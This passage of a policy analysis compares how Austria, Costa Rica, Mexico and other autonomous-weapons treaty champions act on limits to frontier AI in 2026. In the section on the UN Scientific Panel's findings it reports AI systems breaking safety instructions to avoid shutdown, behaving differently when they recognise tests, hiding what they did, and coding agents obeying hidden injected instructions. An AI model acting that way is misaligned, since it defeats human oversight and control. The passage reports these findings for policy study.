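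The lists of signatories suggest that most governments see no conflict between the 2026 statements. Sixteen of the 20 states that signed the Call at its launch had already endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which emphasises access. Of the New Delhi endorsers, 18 per cent signed the Call, compared with 4 per cent of all other states. The lists overlap partly because both include many European countries and governments that regularly attend AI summits, but endorsing a text about access clearly did not put governments off signing one about control. Neither text includes a cap, so the lists can't show what these governments would do if they had to choose between access and control.

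### What a bloc text reveals about one member

The BRICS leaders list consensus among their principles, and the Group of 77 also works by agreement among its members. A government that joins a bloc's declaration could therefore accept the wording, but may not have wanted every sentence. The declaration is even weaker evidence of each member's views on what it leaves out. Russia alone could have kept a frontier AI limit out of the BRICS statement, and outsiders would not know whether Brazil had asked for one.

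The chair usually has more influence than the other members, so the 2025 statement is probably better evidence of Brazil's position than of Ethiopia's. But access to AI remained the main theme after India took over the chair. D'Auria also reports that Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, which are BRICS partners rather than members, endorsed the 2025 statement. This suggests that the emphasis on access was shared and not just Brazil's preference. Cardoso (2025), in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, writes that the guidelines were to shape the group's common stance in talks with the richest countries. A government may ask for more in such a text than it expects to get.

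A bloc text can be misleading about a single member. The leaders of South Africa and the United Arab Emirates joined the BRICS declaration in New Delhi on 12 September 2026, and both countries signed the Call for Control nine days later. None of the other nine BRICS members was among the Call's early signatories, and the BRICS texts gave no reason to expect these two to differ from the rest.

Members of the Group of 77 signed the Call at its launch at a much lower rate than other states. Five members signed (Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates), or about 4 per cent of the group, compared with 15 of the 60 or so states outside it, or about 25 per cent. This gap is much larger than any between treaty supporters and other states. It could reflect a real preference for access to AI over limits on it, or simply which governments Støre and Stubb contacted.

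## Austria after the 2024 Vienna conference

Austria belongs to neither the Group of 77 nor BRICS, so its own choices are easier to identify than Brazil's. It has done as much as any state to promote an autonomous weapons treaty, and in 2026 its leaders began to talk a good deal about frontier AI. If support for one cause leads to support for the other, Austria is one of the states most likely to support both.

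### The conference at the Hofburg

The Austrian foreign ministry held its conference on autonomous weapons, "Humanity at the Crossroads", in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. More than 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* calls it the biggest gathering on the subject outside the UN. Opponents of a treaty came too. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists speeches by Australia, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

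After the ministers spoke, four expert panels discussed the future of armed conflict, legal accountability, human dignity, and how the handling of autonomous weapons would shape relations between people and technology. Austrian diplomats and officials from the Netherlands, Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Costa Rica chaired the panels. Only the fourth panel's subject extended much beyond war, and it also started from weapons.

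Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian foreign ministry's disarmament director, read out a chair's summary at the end of the conference. This is the host's own account of the meeting, which delegations don't negotiate and which binds nobody. According to Article 36's *Vienna Conference*, Austria invited states to associate themselves with the "key points" and planned to send the document to the UN Secretary-General for his report on autonomous weapons. The summary ended with a promise to work "with all interested stakeholders for an international legal instrument". The word "interested" leaves room to proceed without reluctant states, and RUSI's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, reports that Austria made clear it would start negotiating without them.

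In *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, Klare (2024) names twelve states that supported negotiating a treaty: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, New Zealand, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa and Switzerland. Seven others (Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States) still thought the CCW was the right forum.

Austria's allies in Vienna were mostly not its allies on frontier AI two years later. Only three of the twelve (Austria, Germany and South Africa) appear on the lists for the 2026 frontier AI statements, either the early lists for the Call for Control or the Paris list. Five of the seven appear on them, all except Italy and the United States. Klare gives examples rather than a full count. News.at's *Warum ausgerechnet KI-Pionier Geoffrey Hinton Österreichs Plan für Wien unterstützt* (2026) reports that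 the Call's list had grown to 31 countries by 23 October, so the count of three may have risen.

### What the "Oppenheimer moment" referred to

"This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation," Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, told the conference in his opening speech. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb and later argued for controls on nuclear weapons. Quoted alone, Schallenberg's line could easily be read as a warning about AI in general, because people who build frontier models and then ask governments to restrain them resemble Oppenheimer at least as closely as drone manufacturers do.

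Schallenberg was talking about weapons. In the passages that reporters quoted, he asked for international rules to ensure human control and wanted to keep machines from deciding "who lives and who dies" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post). According to Klare, Schallenberg also described a "ring of fire" of wars from Ukraine through the Middle East to the Sahel, and warned that the "preventative window" for action was closing.

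Two later Austrian texts confirm the narrow meaning. Austria's 2024 submission to the Secretary-General used the phrase directly after a sentence about "the challenge of regulating these weapons". It described the separate international talks on military AI as useful but complementary, so the phrase did not even cover every military use of AI. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian disarmament diplomat in Geneva, explained the phrase again in an article for the military ethics journal Ethik und Militär (*Autonomous Weapons Systems*). He took the comparison to mean that governments still had some chance to regulate autonomous weapons before armies used them widely, although early versions already existed.

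However, the reasoning behind the phrase would extend easily to frontier AI. Schallenberg complained that "technology is moving ahead with racing speed, while politics is lagging behind", and signatories of the Call for Control had almost exactly the same worry in 2026. Austria also wants to prohibit any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control. Frontier developers would struggle to show that their models pass that test. Bilgeri asked how anyone can answer for an algorithm that nobody sufficiently understands, and the same question could apply to a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's servers.

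On weapons, Austria is on the fourth step of the scale. It wants a two-tier treaty whose prohibitions would also cover weapons that target people in ways that violate human dignity. This position does not depend on one minister, since twelve days before the conference the Austrian parliament adopted an all-party motion urging the government to keep working for a binding instrument.

### What Jaan Tallinn asked for

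The organisers chose Jaan Tallinn as the keynote speaker. He co-founded Skype and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which studies threats to human survival, and was an early investor in DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. With that background, he might have used the speech to argue for limits on frontier models.

Tallinn seems to have kept to the subject of the conference. Article 36 reports that he emphasised the targeting of people, which the chair's summary also treated as a very pressing ethical issue. In his reported remarks, he came closest to frontier AI when he said that "Silicon Valley's incentives might not be aligned with the rest of humanity," according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *AI faces its 'Oppenheimer Moment' during killer robot arms race*. The report presents this as a worry about the financial incentives that make killer robots harder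 to control.

Two people from the Future of Life Institute, a US-based group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also sat on panels. One was its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, who wanted the General Assembly, rather than the CCW, to negotiate the weapons treaty. The conference therefore brought Austrian diplomats into contact with several people who worried about both autonomous weapons and advanced AI. Any effect this contact had on the diplomats' support for limits on frontier AI was slow to appear.

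Kmentt, who designed the conference, told Bloomberg that classical arms control doesn't work for autonomous weapons because they are "a combination of dual-use technologies" rather than a single system. He implied that governments might have to rely on export controls and existing humanitarian law for the time being, which was a surprisingly cautious position for the designer of a treaty conference. His argument about dual-use technologies would apply more strongly to frontier models.

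### The New York forum of September 2026

Austria had a good opportunity to connect the two causes on 23 September 2026. While the Security Council heard about the dangers of frontier AI, ministers and officials met elsewhere in New York to urge negotiations on autonomous weapons. Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines sponsored the forum, along with the UN human rights office, the ICRC, the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former leaders. All the government sponsors except Nigeria are treaty champions, and Nigeria could arguably now be counted as one because it held the event in its New York building.

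Beate Meinl-Reisinger, by then Austria's foreign minister, said that states had agreed on elements for an instrument and must now decide to negotiate. "The time for discussions on where the action is needed is over," she said in the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, wanted rules that preserve human judgement and assure states that restraint will not harm their security. In the remarks the institute published, no minister or official asked for limits on frontier models.

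A day later, the institute itself called for limits on frontier AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI companies before they develop or release a system, and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself. The halt belongs on the fourth step. The institute, a co-sponsor of the weapons forum, was demanding for frontier AI roughly what Austria demands for weapons, in the same week and city, but the governments alongside it did not take up the idea. They may have wanted to keep the forum on its topic. The CCW conference was two months away, and a second, more divisive demand could have lost them support for the first.

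### Austria's record on frontier AI

Austria reportedly joined the Call for Control in the days around the forum. It was not among the nine signatories in Paris that November, though its absence there proves little. The table lists the Call alongside Austria's other main actions on AI outside the weapons debate.

| Date | Act | Austria's role | Place on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | EU AI Act | One of 27 governments | Third step, and a frontier AI limit |
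| June 2026 | Request to explore bringing Anthropic to the EU | Own initiative | Off the scale |
| July 2026 | Demand for a binding international framework | Own initiative | Third step, but no clear frontier AI limit |
| September 2026 | Call for Control | Joined within days of the launch | Third step in a weak form |
| October 2026 | Proposal for a UN AI centre in Vienna | Own initiative | Second step, perhaps third |
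| November 2026 | Proposal to pool European computing power | Own initiative | Off the scale |

*Anthropic in the EU?* (McCann, 2026) reports that Austria urged the European Commission in June to explore establishing Anthropic inside the EU. The request followed American restrictions that cut off foreigners from the company's most advanced models. The main attraction must have been access rather than easier supervision, since the AI Act already covers models that American companies offer in Europe. Austria was worried about losing the use of a frontier model, and many members of the Group of 77 have the same worry.

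Austria made its strongest demand a week later, at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, represented the chancellor there. He said that the world now needed a binding international framework for AI, and that it might be too late to act if governments waited until scientists had proved every effect. Schallenberg had argued for a weapons treaty in much the same way.

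What Pröll wanted the framework to contain was quite different, though. APA-OTS's *Pröll setzt sich in Genf für globale KI-Regeln ein* (2026), a government press release, is mostly about children. Austria joined 16 other states in a coalition to protect them from manipulation, deepfakes and harmful content, and Pröll presented this as a continuation of Austria's social media ban for under-14s. Such rules could bind a frontier developer, but they would restrict how its products treat children rather than what it may train. (Pröll also met the Irish minister for AI, whose government is a treaty champion too. They discussed a social media ban for young people.)

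### A UN centre without new bans

Austria's most original contribution on frontier AI is its proposal for a UN centre in Vienna. Pröll presented it in late October at an online leaders' meeting that Finland and Norway called to discuss control of the most capable models. The centre could evaluate models, develop standards and help states build trust in one another. News.at reports that its cost and timing are undecided and that the UN has made no decision. At the same meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that governments try practical cooperation before building new international structures.

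The Austrian government wants to imitate two organisations already in Vienna, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the commission preparing for the treaty that bans nuclear tests. The agency's inspectors check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and the commission runs a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions. Both verify prohibitions or limits, so a centre that did the same for AI would need comparable prohibitions or limits to verify.

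Austrian leaders have given different impressions of whether they want that. Heute's *Kanzler will weltweite KI-Kontrolle nach Wien holen* (2026) describes the centre as a place to develop international AI rules, and Vindobona's *Austria and AI Governance* (2026) describes an ambition to make Vienna a hub for regulation and security research. Chancellor Christian Stocker reportedly spoke in November of a body in Vienna that would draw up the rules. That quotation comes from Life.ru, a Russian tabloid and a weak source for what he said, but it agrees with the Austrian coverage.

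Pröll then ruled out the stronger reading in a speech on 19 November, published in APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026), saying that the centre was expressly not about new bans or additional regulation. He said its purpose was to understand the technology, recognise risks in time and build trust between states. The centre therefore remains on the second step, with testing and shared information, unless Stocker's version prevails.

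The audience may explain the difference. Pröll was launching an AI agenda meant to keep Austria prosperous and able to act, and a promise of new prohibitions would have fit poorly with it. He did take the risks seriously, and repeated a warning that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it. The warning came from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI and had welcomed the Austrian plan. A government that accepts this warning about weapons asks for a ban, but in this case Pröll drew the opposite conclusion.

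Austria's initiatives on civilian AI usually concern Europe's independence or its access to the technology, and the rest of the agenda fits this pattern. The agenda's main European proposal is a community for computing power, in which states would connect some of their capacity and invest together, as they once did with coal and steel. Researchers and companies would share the result. Austria also initiated an EU declaration on digital sovereignty, which the Austrian Academy of Sciences welcomed as a response to Europe's dependence on foreign countries and companies.

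### What Austria owes to the EU

The only binding limit on frontier AI in Austria's record is the EU's AI Act. EU governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, three weeks after the Vienna conference. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If a developer fails to comply, the European Commission can restrict the model on the EU market or have it withdrawn. The Act meets the definition of a frontier AI limit because it restricts what companies may release, although the Commission cannot stop a company from training a model in California.

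Through this law, Austria already backs a stronger measure than any in the two 2026 statements. So do Belgium and Ireland, the other EU members that champion a weapons treaty. But Estonia and Poland, which oppose such a treaty, have the same obligations, and the Act does not apply to AI that armies use exclusively for military purposes. EU membership therefore explains this part of Austria's position much better than concern about autonomous weapons does.

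Austria has been slow to enforce the EU's AI rules. Every EU member had to set up national supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, and more than a year later Austria still had none, according to Süleyman Zorba of the opposition Greens in APA-OTS's *Zorba/Grüne zu Stocker* (2026). Zorba liked the idea of a UN centre in Vienna but said that international initiatives are only as credible as a government's work at home. He has an interest in making the government look bad, and the gap matters less for frontier models than he implies, because the Commission supervises those. Still, the delay suggests that AI oversight was not a high priority for the government.

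The dispute over delaying the EU AI Act is a poor test of Austria's views on frontier AI. The delay the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. A government could support or oppose it without taking a position on frontier models.

EU membership gives Austria influence over frontier AI that it lacks over weapons. RUSI's main objection to the Vienna approach was that a strict treaty among willing states would apply only in countries that don't want autonomous weapons anyway. The EU's 27 countries, if willing, would be in a stronger position on AI because frontier developers want them as customers. If Austria wanted tighter limits on frontier models, the obvious route would be to ask for them in Brussels, but the initiatives it has started there in 2026 concern access.

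### The Chancellery and the Foreign Ministry

Austria's foreign ministry handles autonomous weapons, while the Federal Chancellery is mainly responsible for frontier AI. Kmentt's department at the ministry includes a unit for conventional weapons and new technologies, and its staff have worked on autonomous weapons for years, through changes of minister and government. At the Chancellery, Pröll is also responsible for digital government and has to promote the economy. The foreign ministry will help settle the tasks and funding of the UN centre, so it and the Chancellery may soon have to agree on at least one text.

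This division probably explains some of the contrast. Disarmament diplomats deal with weapons that might kill the wrong person, and they normally seek prohibitions, while an official in charge of digitalisation deals with a technology the country wants more of. The two groups have some contact, since Bilgeri had worked on the Council of Europe's AI rules before he moved to Geneva, but one diplomat's experience in both fields does not mean Austria has a joint policy.

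Austria's next opportunity to take up frontier AI will come at the Security Council. Frings (2026), in *Kanzler möchte KI-Zentrum der UNO nach Wien holen*, notes that Austria has the seat it sought for 2027 and 2028. Each member presides for a month at a time and can propose a meeting on a subject of its choice, as France did with frontier AI in September 2026. Foreign ministry diplomats will speak for Austria there, on a subject the Chancellery has so far handled.

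## Costa Rica and Mexico

Austria's foreign ministry handles autonomous weapons and its Chancellery handles frontier AI, but in Costa Rica one diplomat worked on both subjects within a year. Maritza Chan Valverde, then Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, chaired the First Committee in autumn 2024, when it approved the second resolution on autonomous weapons, and spent much of 2025 negotiating the terms of two new UN bodies on civilian AI. Costa Rica's record should therefore help show whether close knowledge of the weapons debate makes a government want limits on frontier AI. Mexico is a useful comparison because it shares Costa Rica's region and position on weapons, but its main AI initiative at the UN concerned nuclear command.

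### The Belén conference

At a meeting of campaigners in February 2023, Costa Rica's vice minister for multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, said of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, "We cannot wait any longer" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Shortly afterwards, his government hosted a conference in Belén, near San José, to promote one.

The conference took place on 23 and 24 February. Costa Rica organised it with FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, and 13 states attended as observers. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic describes Costa Rica as the first country to host a regional meeting on the subject.

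In the Belén Communiqué, the participants called for "the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" with prohibitions and regulations. That puts Costa Rica on the fourth step of the weapons scale. Stop Killer Robots' *Significant act of political leadership as 33 Latin American and Caribbean States* attributes the communiqué to 33 states, while Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* reports that 29 took part in the conference. Perhaps a few governments endorsed the communiqué without attending.

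The communiqué contained no timetable or plan for the negotiations. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* credits it with making political work outside the CCW seem normal and with involving Caribbean states that are not represented in Geneva. Costa Rica had in effect built a new forum because talks in the CCW had stalled, and it took a similar interest in forums when it turned to civilian AI.

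Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, the president of the ICRC, warned the conference that without limits on autonomous weapons, people could suffer a "loss of control over the use of force" (Spoljaric Egger (2023), in *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*). She meant control over who gets attacked and when, though today the phrase is easy to misread as a warning about losing control of frontier AI. A government could agree with her and have no view on whether people can control a frontier model. Most governments probably had no such view, because ChatGPT was less than three months old.

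### Negotiating the Panel and the Dialogue

In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology in which they decided to create the two UN bodies, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI. The idea did not come from Costa Rica. Governments left the details for later, and that November the president of the General Assembly appointed Chan and her Spanish counterpart, Héctor Gómez Hernández, to lead the talks. *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the two ambassadors held the first consultations on 17 January 2025.

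*UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, lists an outline of the resolution in February, a first full draft in March and three revisions by 24 June. On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated a fourth revision under a "silence procedure", meaning the text would count as agreed unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. On 26 August, the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, 79/325, without a vote.

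In *Artificial Intelligence*, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the two ambassadors' leadership as key to that consensus. The ministry has an interest in saying so, but the agreement was quick by UN standards. The weapons talks had by then run for eleven years without an agreed text. However, 193 governments will more easily accept a text that doesn't restrict any of them.

### What the bodies may and may not do

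The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They publish one report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular topics when they see a need.

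The Panel's mandate is "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so it has no power to inspect a frontier AI company's models or demand its test results. Its reports must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". If all 40 members became convinced that training should stop at some level, they could describe the evidence for that view, but officially recommending a stop would exceed their mandate.

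The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an even weaker source of rules. Its participants don't vote on rules or license models. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners meet for up to two days a year, and two co-chairs write a summary. The topics include safe AI systems, human oversight, human rights, open models and help for countries that lack computing power. The Secretary-General has to support both bodies from existing resources and voluntary contributions.

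The second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, offers one small opportunity for something firmer. Its co-chairs will hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas". A government that wanted limits on frontier AI could try to make them one of those areas, though an understanding about priorities would still be far from a limit. The understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

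### How the negotiators excluded military AI

The exclusion of military AI became stricter over successive drafts. In the 4 June draft (UN, 2025), the opening paragraph mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Compact. The UN's next draft, three weeks later, included a direct exclusion: the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". In the final text, the Assembly extended the restriction to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue.

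The drafts don't show who asked for this. States with large AI-equipped armed forces had an obvious motive. Supporters of a weapons treaty may have been content with it too, since another forum on military AI would have given opponents one more reason to delay negotiations in Geneva.

As a result, Costa Rica helped write a resolution that separates its two causes, autonomous weapons and frontier AI. The Panel may assess whether people can control an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, but it may not assess a drone that selects its own targets. The Panel followed this rule in its first report, which left out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse.

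The exclusion does not prevent limits on frontier AI. OpenAI and its competitors train their models for civilian customers, and the main risks that governments raise, including loss of control, can arise without military involvement. These bodies cannot impose such limits because they lack authority over developers.

### What the Panel found in 2026

The Panel had no power to make rules, but its findings were blunt. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the first Dialogue. Its members concluded that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They gave several reasons for thinking that current safeguards are too weak:

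- Nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a good result may be misleading.
- Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts, by hiding instructions in material the agents read.
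- Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and choose what to share with governments. The Panel wrote that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in the Panel's press release (2026) that science offers no guarantee against catastrophic harm from more capable AI, whether the AI acts alone or malicious people use it. His statement is not an estimate of how likely such harm is.

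The second warning came on 21 September, the day Norway and Finland opened the Call for Control. It was the Panel's first thematic brief, which dealt with the Hugging Face incident. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), summarizes it. According to Bengio, researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that let it do so. He said that all three had now come together in a real system.

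The Panel thought the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, which could be fixed. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Safeguards might then stop working once agents understand them well enough to plan around them, and the press release concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling."

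The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would remain controllable. That seems right, because an incident that people managed to stop is little evidence that they could stop a more capable agent.

One sentence in the July report comes close to the fourth step. The Panel wanted rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting to ensure that society does not "build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, this means that some models should not exist. But these kinds of rules are fairly ordinary, and elsewhere the members described options without choosing among them, so calling the sentence a proposal for a ban would be an overstatement.

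These findings carry weight partly because the Panel that agreed to them includes specialists from the United States, China and Russia, as well as Mexico, Brazil, Austria, Belgium and the Philippines. Costa Rica helped to create the Panel but has no member on it. The report represents a "broad consensus", so individual members may disagree with particular points. None of them speaks for a government, so the membership of Carlos Coello Coello, who is Mexican, is not evidence of Mexico's policy.

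A government that puts access first can also find support in the report. The Panel discussed at length unequal computing power, neglected languages and the shortage of skills outside a few countries. It argued that the AI divide is also about who can influence how AI develops, since a country that relies entirely on foreign models may have access to AI but no say over its safeguards. By that argument, more expertise would help Costa Rica oversee frontier models as well as use them. But a country could spend years building that expertise before it asked for any limits.

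### Does building institutions count as backing limits?

The best argument for counting Costa Rica's work is that institutions often come before rules. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, with much the same division of labour between scientists and policymakers. They adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and binding emission targets for rich countries in 1997. Negotiating those targets required some shared account of the science. Spain made a related point when the Assembly debated the AI Panel's membership, saying that AI "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself" (quoted in Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

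But the weapons talks are also a discouraging precedent. Governments in Geneva began by discussing autonomous weapons with experts, and more than a decade later they were still arguing about whether to negotiate a treaty. Governments can use a forum to put off a problem they don't want to solve. Costa Rica organised the Belén conference partly because it was frustrated by the delay.

Chan's role makes the resolution even harder to use as evidence. A facilitator is supposed to find wording that everyone can accept, whatever her own government prefers. Costa Rica may have wanted a stronger Panel and failed to get one, or it may have been happy with the result. In public, Chan emphasised inclusion, saying in Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* that AI was advancing at a pace and scale that "affects all states and countries across the globe". That is a reason to give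 every country a seat, whether the countries then discuss limits or training courses.

The resolution therefore belongs on the first step at most. The third step concerns institutions that would govern AI, and the international Panel set up by the resolution only studies it. A later government could base a limit on the Panel's evidence, and Costa Rica would deserve some credit for that, but it would not mean that Costa Rica had asked for the limit.

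A newspaper article from September 2026 suggests that at least one prominent Costa Rican wants more. Paula Bogantes Zamora, who became the country's science and technology minister in 2023 and launched its national AI strategy in 2024, wrote *La IA avanza más rápido que sus reglas* with Rebecca Finlay, who leads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that brings companies and campaigners together. They complained that scientists who study AI's risks and diplomats who negotiate responses were working separately, and proposed a structured link between them and a common safety baseline. They also noted that several chief executives were asking for slower development because of risks including loss of control.

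A "baseline" could mean anything from a shared testing method to conditions that a model must meet before release, and only such conditions would limit frontier AI. Either way, an opinion article by two individuals doesn't commit the Costa Rican government, so it doesn't change the country's place on the scale.

### Mexico and nuclear command

Mexico also backed the Belén Communiqué, and its record on weapons is at least as strong as Costa Rica's. Both countries are on the fourth step. Mexico contributed to the Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons. For that report, the Assembly had asked governments for their views on weapons, so a submission would be unlikely to discuss the training of language models.

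Mexico's most distinctive step on AI was a text in which it demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems. Its history in nuclear disarmament gave it good reasons to do this that have little to do with frontier AI. In 1967, Latin American governments signed a treaty in Mexico City to keep their region free of nuclear weapons, and the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles later shared a Nobel Peace Prize for his disarmament work. In 2014, Mexico hosted one of the conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons that led to the 2017 treaty banning them.

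An AI system in a nuclear command centre could misread radar data as an attack, or present its conclusion so quickly and confidently that officers have no time to doubt it. Mexico has no nuclear weapons and no say in how other countries control theirs, yet it would suffer from the resulting war. It can reduce that risk only by persuading the nuclear powers to restrain themselves.

Very similar reasoning would support a limit on frontier AI. Mexico has no leading AI developer, it would suffer if a model got out of control, and it can reduce that risk only by persuading others to act. The Panel's finding that nobody can reliably control highly autonomous systems strengthens the parallel, because it is a reason both to keep such systems away from launch decisions and to be careful about building them.

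Mexico has not called for limits on frontier AI in its main UN texts. It asked only for a ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Such a ban has a practical advantage over a cap on training because governments can state it in one sentence, and even nuclear powers that voted against the text say that humans should decide on nuclear use. A cap would need a technical threshold, inspections and the agreement of the United States and China.

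Mexico's nuclear initiative also falls outside the new UN bodies. The Panel and the Dialogue exclude military matters, including nuclear command, so Mexico has to pursue the initiative in the First Committee. Costa Rica and Mexico take similar positions in the weapons debate, but their main contributions on AI go through parts of the UN that are not supposed to overlap.

### Mexico's policy on civilian AI

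At home, Mexico has moved more slowly. It published a national AI strategy in 2018, earlier than almost any other country in Latin America, but the government that took office that December did not continue it. At the end of 2025, Mexico still had no general AI law, although legislators had introduced dozens of bills.

Mexico's government under President Claudia Sheinbaum has put more visible effort into building AI capacity than into limiting frontier AI. In November 2025 it announced Coatlicue, a public supercomputer meant to be the most powerful in Latin America. The project fits the pattern in Brazil and Austria, where governments that campaign against autonomous weapons also want more AI capacity of their own. A state that builds its own computing power does not necessarily oppose limits on frontier AI, and Coatlicue would be far too small to compete with the largest American data centres.

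Mexico has taken mild international positions on civilian AI. It signed the Seoul ministerial statement on frontier AI in 2024 and endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is mostly about access, in February 2026. That November it voted for the Russian draft on AI governance while asking states to respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. The request suggests that Mexico values these two institutions, which Costa Rica helped to set up, but neither can regulate anyone.

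The Seoul statement dealt with assessing and managing the risks of frontier models, so it puts Mexico on the second step at most. This is slightly higher than Costa Rica, but the difference probably means little, because South Korea and Britain invited Mexico to Seoul and Costa Rica does not appear on the list.

### Neither name on the Call for Control

Neither country is on the early lists for the Call for Control. The list has since grown, so one or both may have joined. Neither government appears to have publicly explained its absence.

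Spain and Costa Rica shared the job of negotiating the Panel, but Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, signed the Call on the first day. Working on the Panel therefore did not by itself make a government reluctant to support stronger oversight. But Spain is in the EU and the launch list was heavily European, so Spain's leaders were probably easier for Støre and Stubb to reach.

Nothing in the Call conflicts with what Costa Rica or Mexico had already supported. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories ask UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" as well as to explore a new institution. The Panel and the Dialogue are the obvious mechanisms to build on. The two governments may have preferred to let those bodies become established first, and Mexico's November remark about mandates would fit that explanation. This is only a guess, however,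 and Mexico made the remark in a debate about a different text.

Diplomatic turnover may have been a factor for Costa Rica. A new government took office in May 2026, and by September Chan was no longer the country's ambassador in New York. La Nación's *Embajador Boris Marchegiani pronuncia el discurso de Costa Rica ante la ONU* reports that her successor delivered the General Debate speech on 28 September, a week after the launch. If Costa Rica's work on AI depended heavily on one experienced diplomat, as often happens in small foreign services, the people who received an invitation to sign may have had little connection with the Panel.

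### The two records side by side

| Subject | Costa Rica | Mexico |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | Fourth step, through the Belén Communiqué | Fourth step, through the same communiqué |
| Main initiative on other AI | Co-led the talks on the Panel and the Dialogue | Proposed the text on nuclear command |
| Place of that initiative on the scale | First step at most | Off the scale, because it restricts a military use |
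| Highest step reached on frontier AI | First step at most | Second step at most, through the Seoul statement |
| Early lists for the Call for Control | Absent | Absent |

Both countries therefore rank two or three steps lower on frontier AI than on autonomous weapons. Timidity doesn't explain the gap, since Mexico was willing to confront most of the nuclear powers and Costa Rica was willing to bypass the CCW.

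Their different routes seem to reflect each foreign ministry's existing expertise, but appointments and timing may also have mattered a good deal. Costa Rica also has a long record in nuclear diplomacy, and its ambassador Elayne Whyte Gómez presided over the negotiations for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. It could have proposed the text on nuclear command as naturally as Mexico did, and a Mexican diplomat could have co-led the talks on the Panel.

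Costa Rica's route has more potential to lead to a frontier AI limit than Mexico's, because the Panel studies frontier models and reports to every government. Mexico's route has more force because it contains a prohibition. A proposal could combine the two by using the Panel's evidence to identify a class of models that nobody should train or release, then asking the Assembly to demand a ban on them in the language Mexico used for nuclear weapons. Either country has the diplomatic experience to draft such a proposal before the Dialogue meets in New York in 2027.

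## Sierra Leone and other African states

Fourteen months after the Belén conference, Sierra Leone hosted a regional conference on autonomous weapons for West Africa, much as Costa Rica had done for Latin America. Unlike Costa Rica, it has since signed a statement on frontier AI. It is the only treaty champion on the Paris list and, with Kenya and South Africa, one of three African states on any of the early 2026 lists. Sierra Leone therefore seems to be a good example of support for limits carrying over from weapons to frontier AI, though it may have had other reasons for signing the Paris declaration.

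### The Freetown conference

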